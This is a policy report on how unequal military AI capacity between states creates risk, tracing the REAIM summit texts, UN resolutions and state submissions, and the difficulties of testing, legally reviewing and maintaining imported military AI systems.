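# Gaps Between States in Military AI Capacity as a Source of Risk

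## What the REAIM summit texts say about gaps between states

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces for any purpose. Besides weapons, this includes planning supplies, predicting when engines will need repair, sifting surveillance footage, defending computer networks and suggesting targets to commanders. Some states have gone much further with this than others, and diplomats increasingly treat the unevenness as a problem in itself. The problem can be called "asymmetric risk", meaning risk that arises from gaps between states or falls unequally on states because of those gaps.

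A capability gap is a difference in what armed forces can do with AI. Singapore's forces, for example, are testing and gradually fielding a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the international expert commission GC REAIM. An army without such a system does the same work with maps, radios and staff officers. A governance gap is a difference in the ability to test military AI, review its legality, supervise it and account for what it does. Afina (2024), in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, found that some states have teams that work only on AI, while in other armed forces, perhaps most, the same staff cover AI along with other emerging technologies. A state can narrow the capability gap without narrowing the governance gap, for example by buying an advanced system abroad when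 it has nobody who can check it.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of state-led summits that companies, academics and civil society groups also attend. The Netherlands and South Korea started it to widen a debate that had centred on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Manoj Harjani's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, drew about 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Seoul followed in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit ended with a short, non-binding text that states could endorse: the Call to Action, the Blueprint for Action and the Pathways to Action, respectively.

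### The Seoul Blueprint

The Blueprint, which REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul, has twenty numbered paragraphs, and only a handful relate to gaps between states. Paragraph 14 acknowledges these gaps most plainly, saying that states and regions are at "varying stages" of integrating AI into their armed forces, face different security environments and have different concerns. That sentence presents the differences as a reason for open and inclusive discussion and does not describe them as a hazard.

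Paragraph 15 is about capacity-building, "especially in developing countries". Capacity-building means helping a state gain skills, institutions or tools it lacks. The stated purposes are to let those countries take full part in discussions on governance and to make it easier for them to develop and use military AI responsibly. The first purpose concerns representation, and only the second concerns safety.

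In paragraph 16, endorsers commit to cooperate on capacity-building to reduce the "knowledge gap" on responsible development, deployment and use. This is a gap in governance, as the aim is for more states to know how to handle military AI well. No endorser undertakes to even out how much military AI states have.

Paragraph 6 could deliberately keep some capability gaps open. It calls for controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring potentially harmful military AI, provided that these controls do not undermine fair access to AI in non-military fields. It does not define an irresponsible actor, and the proviso does not cover access to military AI. Some states had wanted a broader safeguard. Afina recorded the view, expressed in consultations before the summit, that measures against misuse of AI in security and defence must not work unfairly against states with limited resources.

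Paragraphs 10 and 11 show how much a governance gap would matter, though neither mentions gaps explicitly. Paragraph 10 lists possible measures for responsible use: rigorous testing and evaluation, verification and accreditation, national oversight, continuous monitoring, training and clear lines of accountability. Paragraph 11 encourages legal review, in which a state checks that a new weapon or method of warfare complies with international law. All of these measures depend on institutions. Testing needs engineers, data and realistic conditions. Accreditation needs an office with the authority to refuse a system that its own armed forces want, and legal review needs lawyers who understand how the software behaves. Harjani noted that only a few countries can conduct legal reviews of new weapons at all, and that AI is harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology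 rather than a countable object. The Blueprint sets no separate expectations for states without these institutions, and its list of measures does not refer to the paragraphs on help.

The Blueprint does not use the phrase "asymmetric risk" or explain how a gap between states would produce danger. Paragraph 3 lists an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI. The sources of risk it gives are design flaws, misuse, unintended consequences such as those of bias, and the interaction of AI with complex regional and global conflicts, but not inequality between states.

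### The Call to Action and the Pathways to Action

The earlier Call to Action (REAIM 2023) is vaguer about help than the Blueprint. It recognises that the use of military AI "differs per state" and asks for international exchange so that all states, especially developing countries, can benefit from the opportunities and deal with the risks. It also invites states to build capacity through research, training and shared lessons. Paragraph 8 adds a warning missing from the Blueprint, that states which fail to adopt AI in time may suffer a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, may cause inadvertent harm. The Call to Action addresses this dilemma to all states and does not suggest that it is sharper for some than for others.

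By 2026 the language on gaps was more direct. Paragraph 6 of the Pathways to Action gives REAIM a role in helping to "bridge gaps between and within regions". These are again governance gaps, in the ability to write policies and guidance and to sustain conditions for responsible design, testing and use. The phrase "within regions" covers differences between neighbours, which can be as large as those between continents. Paragraph 24 lists regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs, exchanges of best practice, directories of contacts and technology cooperation as the means, while "recognizing existing asymmetries". Of these, technology cooperation is the most likely to narrow a capability gap as well.

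The same text raised the standard that states should meet by recommending that they write testing requirements into procurement, tie each system to the uses it has been tested for, conduct legal reviews, and keep audit trails with a mechanism for reporting incidents. Measures against miscalculation and unintended escalation, such as crisis-communication arrangements, appear in paragraph 23. The next paragraph covers asymmetries, but the text does not link these measures to them.

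### The argument that readers draw from the texts

Readers have to piece together the argument that gaps between states create risk, because the REAIM texts do not set it out themselves. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. States differ in what their armed forces can do with AI and in how well they can govern it. *The texts supply this:* the Blueprint in paragraph 14 for capability, the Pathways in paragraph 6 for governance.
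2. A state that adopts military AI late may end up at a military disadvantage. *Supplied,* in paragraph 8 of the Call to Action.
3. States that see themselves falling behind will therefore hurry. *Not supplied.*
4. A state that fields AI without enough testing may cause harm it did not intend. *Supplied,* again in paragraph 8 of the Call.
5. States with weak institutions are the least able to test, review and supervise what they field. *Implied* by the offers of capacity-building, but nowhere stated.
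6. A wide capability gap between rivals makes an arms race, miscalculation or escalation more likely. *Not supplied.* The Blueprint contains the list of dangers without the link to gaps.
7. Gaps between states are therefore a source of risk, and help that narrows them makes states safer. *Not supplied.*

The texts contain nearly all of an argument about accidents but very little of one about rivalry, which readers must mostly supply themselves. The weak point of the argument about accidents is its assumption that lagging states will rush to adopt military AI. Some surely would if they had a better-armed neighbour, but others may wait or do without. Afina reported that many Latin American governments worry more about organised crime than about war with another state, and Costa Rica has no army.

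Whether help reduces risk also depends on which gap it narrows. Better testing and legal review should reduce accidents in any state that puts them into practice. Technology transfers might reassure a weaker state, but they might also give more systems to forces that cannot yet check them.

### The Global Commission's report

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the first summit, gave the fullest official treatment of these gaps in *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025. The commission expected militaries to vary widely in their capacity to develop and use AI, depending on resources, expertise, organisational culture and geopolitical position, and warned that these disparities "may create new power asymmetries". It also said that unequal access to data, resources and talent can deepen a divide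 between AI "haves" and "have-nots".

The commissioners also described how AI might push rivals toward conflict. When a state does not know what an adversary intends or what the adversary's AI can do, growing fear can increase the pressure to escalate. Faster operations could make this worse between nuclear powers, because each fears losing its arsenal in a rapid AI-enabled strike.

This goes well beyond the summit texts and supplies much of the material for the argument about rivalry, but it does not fully prove that argument. The passage on escalation is about uncertainty, and evenly matched rivals can be just as uncertain about each other as unequal ones. The commissioners also acknowledged that AI could encourage restraint in some other nations by convincingly demonstrating a nation's strength, so a visible gap might sometimes deter. They said that talk of risk should rest on evidence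 and not on what systems could "potentially do", but their own remarks on asymmetry are cautious forecasts, and they give no detailed example of a gap that led to a crisis.

The commission was more concrete about remedies. It proposed a central network of experts, with a coordinating hub, to spread knowledge and help states build capacity. The drafters in A Coruña took note of the commission's report in paragraph 4 of the Pathways, but the regional centres and hubs they listed form a looser arrangement than the network the commission proposed.

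### What states asked for in the consultations

Before the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea, with regional partners, held five consultations between February and June 2024, four in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago and one online for Europe and North America. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five. Afina recorded requests that were more practical than anything in the Blueprint. States wanted regular, formal channels for sharing information and good practice. They also saw a use for guidance on legal compliance, especially for governments without the staff to work it out alone, and for training to a common standard, perhaps with certificates. African representatives supported regional working groups on technical questions such as computing power, data and the opacity of AI systems.

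Small Caribbean states that had agreed to let larger states help them fight crime complained about the use of AI in these operations. The larger states often used it in ways the host governments could not see, and the hosts had no means of holding them to account. The hosts were interested in transparency standards for such operations. Here the gap does harm even without an arms race or rushed purchase, because the weaker state cannot supervise what the stronger one does on its territory.

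A second round of five consultations followed in 2025. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, described differences in capacity as a "structural feature" of the field, and states named limited capacity as one of the risks. Some participants complained that the earlier REAIM texts had dealt too little with the AI divide. Several states also linked regional imbalances to a higher risk of escalation. Here governments make the argument about rivalry themselves, but it is reported as their opinion, without named cases. Their proposals included a neutral UN body to coordinate regional capacity-building and a UN-led index to measure what each state needs, neither of which is in the Pathways to Action.

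### Who endorsed the texts, and what a voluntary promise is worth

Support among the permanent members of the UN Security Council has narrowed since 2023. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 states behind the Call to Action, including every permanent member except Russia. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that 61 of the 96 states at the Seoul summit endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States. China, India and Israel did not endorse it, and the organisers had excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. A few states joined afterwards, since GC REAIM counted 63 a year later.

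Only 35 of about 80 states signed at first in A Coruña, and the United States and China were not among them, Monika Ermert reported for heise online in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has a later list of 45 states, which still includes neither country. Four of the 45 are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). So the REAIM text with the most direct language on gaps lacks the signatures of the two leading military AI powers, and it has few from Africa and Latin America, two of the regions where its offers of help would matter most.

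Gaps in national governance partly explain why some states have not endorsed REAIM texts. Afina found that some governments in the 2025 consultations said they could not endorse a text because they had no national policy on military AI to compare it with, and that some had no ministry clearly in charge of the subject. A few first saw the Blueprint at the summit, too late for their own clearance procedures. Other objections were unrelated to capacity. Several Latin American states disliked the reference to nuclear weapons, and many governments in all regions preferred to negotiate inside the United Nations, where the General Assembly had by then taken up the subject.

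All three texts are voluntary, and their wording on help is weak even for voluntary texts. The Blueprint's endorsers only "invite all stakeholders" to do what its paragraphs describe, so even the commitment in paragraph 16 is an invitation to commit. None of the texts contains a budget, a deadline or a named donor. Harjani's main criticism was that the Blueprint could not advance governance without resources. He suggested that states pay to expand the Global Commission's mandate so that it could support implementation. The commission instead ended its work in September 2025, according to HCSS, the Hague research centre that served as its secretariat.

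Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges every party to determine whether a new weapon would breach international law. The REAIM texts do not entitle states to any help with these reviews, which is awkward for poorer states. Afina reported that participants in 2025 also feared states would apply a non-binding text unevenly and as they pleased, especially while it did not set different expectations for states that can build advanced AI and those that cannot.

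Voluntary texts can still influence what states do. Participants in the African consultation credited the 2024 meetings with prompting new national strategies, and others told Afina that REAIM discussions had informed their legal reviews. These are the participants' own assessments, and they mostly concern steps a government can take by itself. Test facilities, trained engineers and weapons lawyers cost money every year, and some participants pointed to cuts in international aid and asked which institution would deliver the programmes.

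## How the UN General Assembly took up the issue

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits, brought military AI to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 2024, soon after the Seoul summit. All 193 UN members have a vote there, including the many that never endorsed a REAIM text. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, debates and votes on each draft resolution before the full Assembly does. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects like this one carry political weight but are not legally binding.

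### Resolution 79/239

The General Assembly adopted the first text, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), or resolution 79/239, on 24 December 2024. Two passages concern gaps between states. In the preamble, which sets out the reasons for the resolution, the Assembly recognised a need to narrow "digital and artificial intelligence divides" in economies and societies, both between and within countries at different levels of development. This is the language of economic development, which is odd in a resolution that excludes civilian AI from its scope a few lines earlier. The preamble also lists dangers of military AI in general, among them an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of military AI to armed groups, but, like the Seoul Blueprint, it does not connect them with the divides.

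The second passage, paragraph 6, is in the operative part, where the Assembly sets out its decisions and requests. In it, the Assembly "resolves to bridge the divides between countries" with regard to responsible military AI and calls on states to cooperate "on a voluntary basis" by assisting developing countries and sharing knowledge with them. The Assembly can't bridge these divides itself because it has no test engineers or weapons lawyers to send, so the outcome depends on whether states choose to help.

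The help is also limited to exchanging good practices and lessons learned on responsible use. A state could answer the call by sending an officer to speak at a workshop. Paragraph 6 does not mention money, equipment, software or access to a test range, and nobody has to report what they gave. Paragraph 4 encourages UN bodies to spread knowledge too, again using voluntary contributions.

The divides in paragraph 6 are therefore gaps in governance. The preamble describes "responsible" AI as human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy AI that armed forces use in compliance with international law. A developing country could cite paragraph 6 when asking how other states test a targeting system, but not when requesting the system itself.

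### The Secretary-General's report

In paragraph 7 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views and report back. The resulting report was the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025, document A/80/78). It was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

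States had two months to reply, and the annex contains submissions from 31 of them. Egypt is the only African state among them, and the United States is absent. A two-month deadline is hardest on governments with nobody assigned to the subject, though there may have been many other reasons for not replying in time. The report probably understates how much the least equipped states worry about capacity gaps, because it includes so few of them.

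In the summary of states' views, paragraph 16 lists five concerns about AI: faster decision-making, loss of human control, misuse, excessive trust in machines, and "Deepening technological asymmetries between States". Paragraph 17 records a suggestion that "increasing imbalances between States could lead to increased instability" and so undermine international peace and security. The REAIM texts do not make this link between gaps and danger.

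Both lines come from sections that summarise what states wrote, "without prejudice to their individual positions", and are not findings by the United Nations. The wording gives some indication of how much support each view had. "Several States" expressed concern about an arms race, while the point about imbalances "was suggested", perhaps by a single government. The summary does not explain how an imbalance would produce instability, and it cites no case. The 2026 war with Iran has some bearing on whether imbalances cause instability in practice.

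Guterres's own observations, which begin at paragraph 55, make a narrower case. In paragraph 64 he encouraged states to explore capacity-building and other efforts to ensure "meaningful participation by all States in United Nations processes" on military AI. He called this participation essential for shared understanding, common approaches and reducing risks. In this argument, capacity-building makes the world safer by helping more states follow the discussion, so that the resulting rules are better informed and more widely accepted.

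Guterres did not repeat the claim about asymmetries in his own name. The first challenge he listed was keeping humans responsible and accountable. His case for capacity-building is easier to defend than the one in paragraph 17, since a ministry that cannot follow a negotiation cannot influence it. But briefing courses and travel grants for diplomats would meet that need without helping an army that cannot test what it buys.

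### What states said about the gaps

The line about asymmetries closely resembles Argentina's submission to the United Nations, which listed the "Risk of entrenching technological asymmetries between States" alongside proliferation, undetected bias and a lower threshold for using force. Argentina wanted international cooperation to bridge the gaps. It also warned against general or premature regulation that would limit the independent development of legitimate defensive technology. Argentina may have thought that early rules could preserve the existing order, which would make the two positions consistent.

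Indonesia went further than any of the other governments compared here. It warned that AI could worsen imbalances in military power, and it separated the capability gap from the governance gap, noting that developing countries are constrained in both their AI capabilities and their "ability to govern these technologies effectively". If the governance gap remained, Indonesia argued, global governance would suffer because many states would be "ill-equipped" to handle problems that cross borders. It also thought that unequal access to money, people and technology risked "heightening the potential for conflict". The governance argument is reasoned, since rules that many states cannot apply will not work well, but Indonesia asserted the link to conflict without explaining which states would fight each other or why.

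Pakistan explained more of how such a gap could be dangerous, though it did not present this as an argument about gaps. Its submission focused on regions with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan borders a nuclear-armed rival, India. Pakistan warned that AI that sifts intelligence and surveillance data can give "a false sense of confidence" to a state considering a pre-emptive strike on its enemy's nuclear forces. A state that believes it can find all the enemy's missiles has more reason to strike first, and an enemy that suspects this has more reason to launch early. The danger comes from the belief in an advantage, which might be wrong and which two evenly matched rivals could both hold. But a real and growing gap would make that belief more tempting, so Pakistan's warning helps explain the bare suggestion in paragraph 17.

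China addressed inequality by calling for restraint. It asked all states, especially the major powers, not to pursue "absolute military superiority" with AI or harm the legitimate security interests of other states. China is one of the leading military AI powers, and it proposed no way to tell legitimate defence from a bid for superiority. Its proposal on assistance was fairly modest, a call for cooperation on capacity-building "regarding AI governance".

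Iran warned that the digital divide could become an "AI divide", and to prevent this it wanted rules made only by consensus within the United Nations. El Salvador, one of the smaller states to reply, wrote that Latin American and Caribbean countries lag behind developed ones in the technology and training that help a government identify the opportunities and risks of AI. A government that lacks these may not know what help to ask for.

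### The dispute over technology transfer and export controls

States that agreed on closing gaps disagreed about what they should share with each other. One group wanted technology as well as advice, and objected to rules that might keep them from getting it. The main example of such rules is export controls, under which a state bans or requires a licence for foreign sales of sensitive goods, such as weapons, advanced chips or certain software. Many of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military purposes.

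Egypt made the broadest claim, asking for investment in people, technology transfer and shared knowledge to preserve the right of developing countries to benefit from "the various AI military applications". It accepted that states must keep AI from armed groups and curb malicious use, but wanted this balanced against states' right to acquire AI and dual-use technologies. It rejected "any type of discriminatory export controls" and arbitrary international oversight. A sentence in paragraph 32 of the United Nations summary follows this wording closely, again without naming a state.

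Indonesia also asked for technology transfer, education, joint research and technical training, and opposed conditions or barriers that would restrict fair access. India and Pakistan asked for less. India insisted that "Access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted", and Pakistan defended non-discriminatory access to the peaceful uses of AI. Neither claim extends to weapons or targeting software, but both are hard to separate from Egypt's in practice because hospitals and air forces can use the same chips and models.

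South Korea, a REAIM host, took the other approach. Its submission gave capacity-building the same two purposes as the Blueprint, participation in debates and responsible use, and proposed exchanging knowledge, good practices and lessons learned to achieve them. It did not mention technology transfer. It called for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from irresponsible actors, but left out the Blueprint's proviso about fair access to civilian AI. Norway likewise expected a shared knowledge base to "close gaps", and encouraged states to publish their military AI strategies.

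Some governments took positions between these two. Chile, which had hosted a REAIM regional workshop, wanted to reduce AI gaps between developed and developing countries and supported capacity-building in language close to the Blueprint's. Unlike South Korea, it kept the proviso about fair access when it called for controls. Peru asked for equitable access to knowledge and technological capabilities and, in the same sentence, for the non-proliferation of AI-based military technologies.

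A similar, decades-old dispute in arms control came up again in the First Committee in November 2025. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States about a draft on science and technology, said that none of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons entitles a state to obtain technologies or materials from others, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Later in the meeting, Iran asserted an "inalienable right of all States to develop and use emerging technologies" and said that a few countries must not monopolise them. The French statement shows the opposition a claim like Egypt's would face, although it did not concern AI.

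Each side has a reasonable case. Without an agreed definition of an irresponsible actor, controls let the supplier decide who is responsible, and suppliers tend to favour their allies. Advice alone also leaves a poorer state dependent on foreign companies, and the Secretary-General's summary lists "Excessive reliance on external providers" among the technological risks. But the same list includes poor testing and insufficiently trained operators, and transferring military systems would give more of them to forces with those problems. Egypt asked for skills and technology together but did not say that the skills should come first, the condition that would matter most for safety.

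India and Russia fit neither group well. India said that any regulation should take account of "relevant national capacities", which could mean lighter duties for states with fewer resources. It also reported that it was developing its own framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI. Russia objected to "responsible" use, the standard that help was supposed to spread, as a concept "promoted by Western countries" that rests on criteria unknown to international law. It also saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions on AI-based weapons.

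### Resolution 80/58 and its opponents

Guterres had recommended concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. In their submissions, several states proposed a body such as an open-ended working group, which holds a series of formal meetings open to every UN member. Others thought a new UN process was inappropriate for the time being. When the Netherlands and South Korea tabled a second resolution in the autumn of 2025, they proposed only three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

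The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing their national approaches, and that the sponsors therefore preferred to go step by step, with no fixed endpoint. The sponsors were thus giving the gap that the Assembly had resolved to bridge a year earlier as a reason to go slowly. The slower pace accommodates small ministries, but the states with the most advanced systems can keep fielding them without new rules while the others catch up.

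The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, although Argentina and Iran had complained about unequal technology.

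In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2025) singled out the two powers' opposition as notable. The United States had reversed its position, having co-sponsored the 2024 draft. Donald Trump had since returned to office, and his administration objected to international regulation of AI in general. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of the technology. Resolution 80/58 creates no such control, so the United States most likely opposed it because it distrusted where the talks might lead. The sponsors' refusal to name an endpoint probably added to that distrust. Israel, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, also changed sides.

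Russia had opposed the first resolution too. It told the committee that the draft promoted an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible" use, exaggerated the risks of AI, and favoured formats that do not include everyone, such as the REAIM summits. Russia also objected to applying human rights law to military AI and to the role given to companies, academics and civil society. It considered the Geneva meeting unnecessary because states could discuss the same subject in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost. It also complained that the sponsors had not settled how the discussion would run or who would approve its final report, and said that at UN consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions.

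Russia also announced that it would vote against several individual paragraphs, including operative paragraph 8, which addresses the divides between countries and is meant to benefit states with less technology. It gave no separate reason for opposing that paragraph, but its general objection to the word "responsible" probably explains it. The 2024 version of the paragraph uses the word twice, once for the divides and once for the help offered to those states. A government that regards the word as a vehicle for Western rules will see the help in the same way. Iran said that it would vote against every paragraph containing the term, which it called ambiguous, selective and restrictive.

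### The Geneva exchanges and the autumn of 2026

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The Assembly had opened them to all member and observer states and to international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. The exchanges therefore partly answered Egypt's and Pakistan's complaint that initiatives outside the United Nations fragment the debate or leave states out.

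The eighth session was about capacity-building. The United States did not attend the exchanges, and its absence mattered particularly for this subject. Good practices and lessons learned have to come from states with experience, and the American armed forces are among the most experienced users of military AI. Other advanced militaries can also offer lessons, but a developing country that buys an American system would learn most from the force that already operates it.

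The exchanges could not make decisions. Resolution 80/58 instructed the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to give the First Committee a written factual summary at the session that opened in September 2026. Such a summary records what participants said and makes no recommendations. The mandate covered only one three-day meeting, so anything more permanent, including the working group that several states had proposed, requires another Assembly decision.

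The dispute over access also continued elsewhere in the Assembly that autumn, in texts on civilian technology. In late November the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia's deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free of dictation by certain countries and corporations, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Fewer than half of the states that took part backed the draft, so states that resent technological dependence do not necessarily vote for Russian proposals.

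China did better with a resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly adopted it again by an overwhelming majority, and the Chinese foreign ministry used the occasion to condemn technological barriers, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). The resolution supports claims to technology for peaceful purposes, like those India and Pakistan had made. Egypt's claim to the military applications of AI goes beyond both China's text, which concerns peaceful uses, and Russia's, which leaves out military AI.

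## When a state buys military AI it cannot test

Afina found that most governments in the 2025 REAIM consultations expected to buy their military AI from abroad, and that many participants saw limits in their country's capacity to buy it responsibly. For these states, the governance gap depends on whether their armed forces can check a foreign product before soldiers rely on it, and still check it five years later.

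### The contract

When a state signs a contract to buy a military AI system, the seller knows what data its engineers used to train the system, where they tested it and how it failed, but the buyer knows only the part of this that the contract entitles it to see and its staff can understand.

UNIDIR ran an exercise at all five consultations to explore what buyers would ask for. Participants played officials who had two months, in an escalating conflict, to buy three AI products: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones and a decision-support system. For each product, they voted for three safeguards out of ten. Access to the seller's training data and test records ranked high for all three products, and repeated legal reviews ranked high for the decision-support system. Regular audits by an independent outsider drew few votes for any product, although an outsider is the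 obvious substitute for a buyer's missing testers. Some participants worried that an auditor would leak secrets. Afina cautioned that the votes indicate what the participants thought and do not represent regional positions.

In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) listed five questions that a state should be able to answer before it signs a contract. Who controls updates and remote access? Which foreign laws bind the supplier? Can the state audit and test the system? What happens after an incident? Can the state drop the supplier without losing the capability? A state that cannot answer them may be "importing dependency" when it thinks it is acquiring a capability.

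### Testing in the buyer's own terrain

Even complete and honest test records describe only the conditions in which the seller tested. In an invented example, a state buys software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. The software scans 10,000 objects and detects 90 of the 100 real targets. The other 9,900 objects are tractors, lorries and sheds. In the seller's tests, the software raised a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects. In the buyer's terrain, where farm vehicles look different and dust blurs the picture, the rate is 5%.

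| | Seller's tests (1%) | Buyer's terrain (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets detected | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 99 | 495 |
| Total alerts | 189 | 585 |
| Share of alerts that are false | about 52% | about 85% |

The operator needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which depends partly on how common real targets are. A 1% error rate sounds reassuring because it is the share of harmless objects that the software wrongly flags, and those objects outnumber the targets by 99 to 1. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were targets and the software found 9 of them, about 92% of the alerts would be false even at the seller's rate.

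To discover the 5% false-alarm rate, somebody has to run the software on local footage in which they already know what every object is, and count the mistakes. The seller's results can't reveal the rate because they include none of the local tractors. Field use wouldn't settle the matter either, because if the operator saw 585 alerts instead of the 189 expected from the seller's figures, the enemy might simply have brought up more vehicles. A small test would be enough. On 300 harmless local objects, a 1% rate would give about 3 false alarms and a 5% rate about 15, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

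UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) describe local acceptance tests as "particularly critical" for systems bought abroad. They also advise states to keep test data separate from training data and to think carefully before letting developers see it, since a developer could tune the system to do well on the test without making it reliable in real use. A poor buyer with only one good set of local footage must therefore choose between giving it to the supplier to improve the system and keeping it as an independent check. Local data are often scarce, a problem that participants in the African consultation raised.

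### Legal review and later updates

Lawyers depend on the same tests. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a reviewer must understand how the developers trained a system and what its test results mean, but need not be an engineer. If the buyer has run no tests, its lawyers have only the seller's figures. In the invented example, those figures would make the software look far better at telling soldiers from farmers than it is. Article 36 does not require a standing committee, so a small state can assign the review to one official. That official would still need technical advice, and when a private company built the system, the people best able to give that advice may work for the seller.

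A supplier with remote access can change a system after the buyer has tested and reviewed it. An update might lower the false-alarm rate or raise it, and a buyer that cannot repeat its tests will not know which. It is also unclear how large a change must be to require a new legal review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in the review of cyber weapons, which also change after their first assessment. UNIDIR recommends periodic legal reviews and monitoring to detect performance changes that could affect a system's compliance with the law. Both require permanent staff, which is harder for a poor state to pay for than a single inspection at delivery.

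Remote access may also let the supplier suspend the system or make it work less well. Argüello noted that foreign laws, sanctions, export controls or government orders could affect whether a product stays available and how it behaves. A buyer could therefore lose a system during a crisis because the supplier's government disapproves of the buyer's conduct. Outsiders might welcome that if the buyer were the aggressor. But a buyer that depends on the system for its defence has a serious weakness, and an enemy that knows of it may be tempted to exploit it.

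### Dependence, accidents and retirement

Many participants in the UNIDIR exercise wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance, including retraining the system, but most of them said their countries lacked the staff and technical skills to maintain such advanced technology. Supplier lock-in begins when a buyer cannot repair the product. It keeps paying the one company that can, and its own staff never learn how. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East, where government agencies do much of the research, strongly favoured a complete handover, while those from Europe and North America showed little interest in one. Some participants also feared that a supplier would sell the same product to their adversaries, and suggested contract clauses to prevent it.

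After an accident, someone has to suspend the system, preserve the records and find out whether the cause was a fault, a hostile intrusion or a human decision. Participants in the exercise proposed designated units for this work. Afina reported that they also wanted contracts to specify who pays for damage, because buyers in the Global South might otherwise have no effective legal recourse against a foreign supplier.

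Accidents are also when a buyer's lack of capacity can most easily endanger its neighbours. If an AI-guided drone crosses a border and the state that launched it cannot establish why, the neighbour has to guess whether it was a malfunction or an attack. Argüello proposed contact points and agreed procedures to help states tell accidents from deliberate acts, but a contact point is of limited use if the state that launched the drone has no records to consult.

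At the end of a system's life, the buyer should delete its data, cancel passwords and cut off the supplier's access. UNIDIR also warned that a second-hand sale could pass an ageing system to a state that knows even less about its faults. In the exercise, control over decommissioning received few votes for any of the three products. That is understandable for officials with two months to equip an army, but real contracts signed in a hurry may well leave it out too.

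### Argüello's case for putting governance first

Irma Argüello, who founded and chairs the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, published the brief in July 2026 and based it on remarks at the UN exchanges in Geneva the month before. Argüello argued that the divide between states that develop military AI and states that adopt it is a security problem as well as a development problem, because it can deepen dependency, reduce oversight and weaken a buyer's bargaining position. Training workshops are useful in this view only if they leave a state with practical abilities, of which the brief lists nine:

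1. shared terms and concepts
2. knowledge of the relevant law and policy
3. assessment of systems, suppliers and data
4. checks on suppliers before purchase
5. supervision and auditing
6. analysis of "red lines", meaning outcomes that the state would treat as unacceptable
7. response to incidents
8. assignment of responsibility
9. safe suspension or retirement of systems

Argüello's main recommendation is that "governance capacity should precede operational capacity". International programmes should first help states to evaluate, supervise and responsibly acquire AI, and only then make it easier for them to obtain sensitive military systems. Egypt left out this condition when it asked the United Nations for skills and technology together.

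Argüello's proposal draws partly on how states manage nuclear risks. States that distrust each other still keep records of nuclear material, review each other's safety practices and prepare for emergencies, because an accident can harm countries far from its source. Argüello wanted similar inventories of military AI models, sensitive data sets, software versions and suppliers, but accepted that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology and that the same intrusive inspections may not be possible.

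The brief makes an argument but offers no measured results, such as a comparison of accidents in states with and without these capacities. The case for testing needs little field evidence, since the arithmetic of false alarms holds for any army. The case for a strict sequence is weaker. Argüello did not say how much governance capacity is enough or who would judge it. If suppliers judged it, the rule would work much like the export controls that several developing countries oppose. A state that expects an attack may also refuse to wait, and testers learn partly by testing real systems. The phased introduction that UNIDIR recommends, with monitoring at each step, may be more realistic because a force could learn on a system before relying on it.

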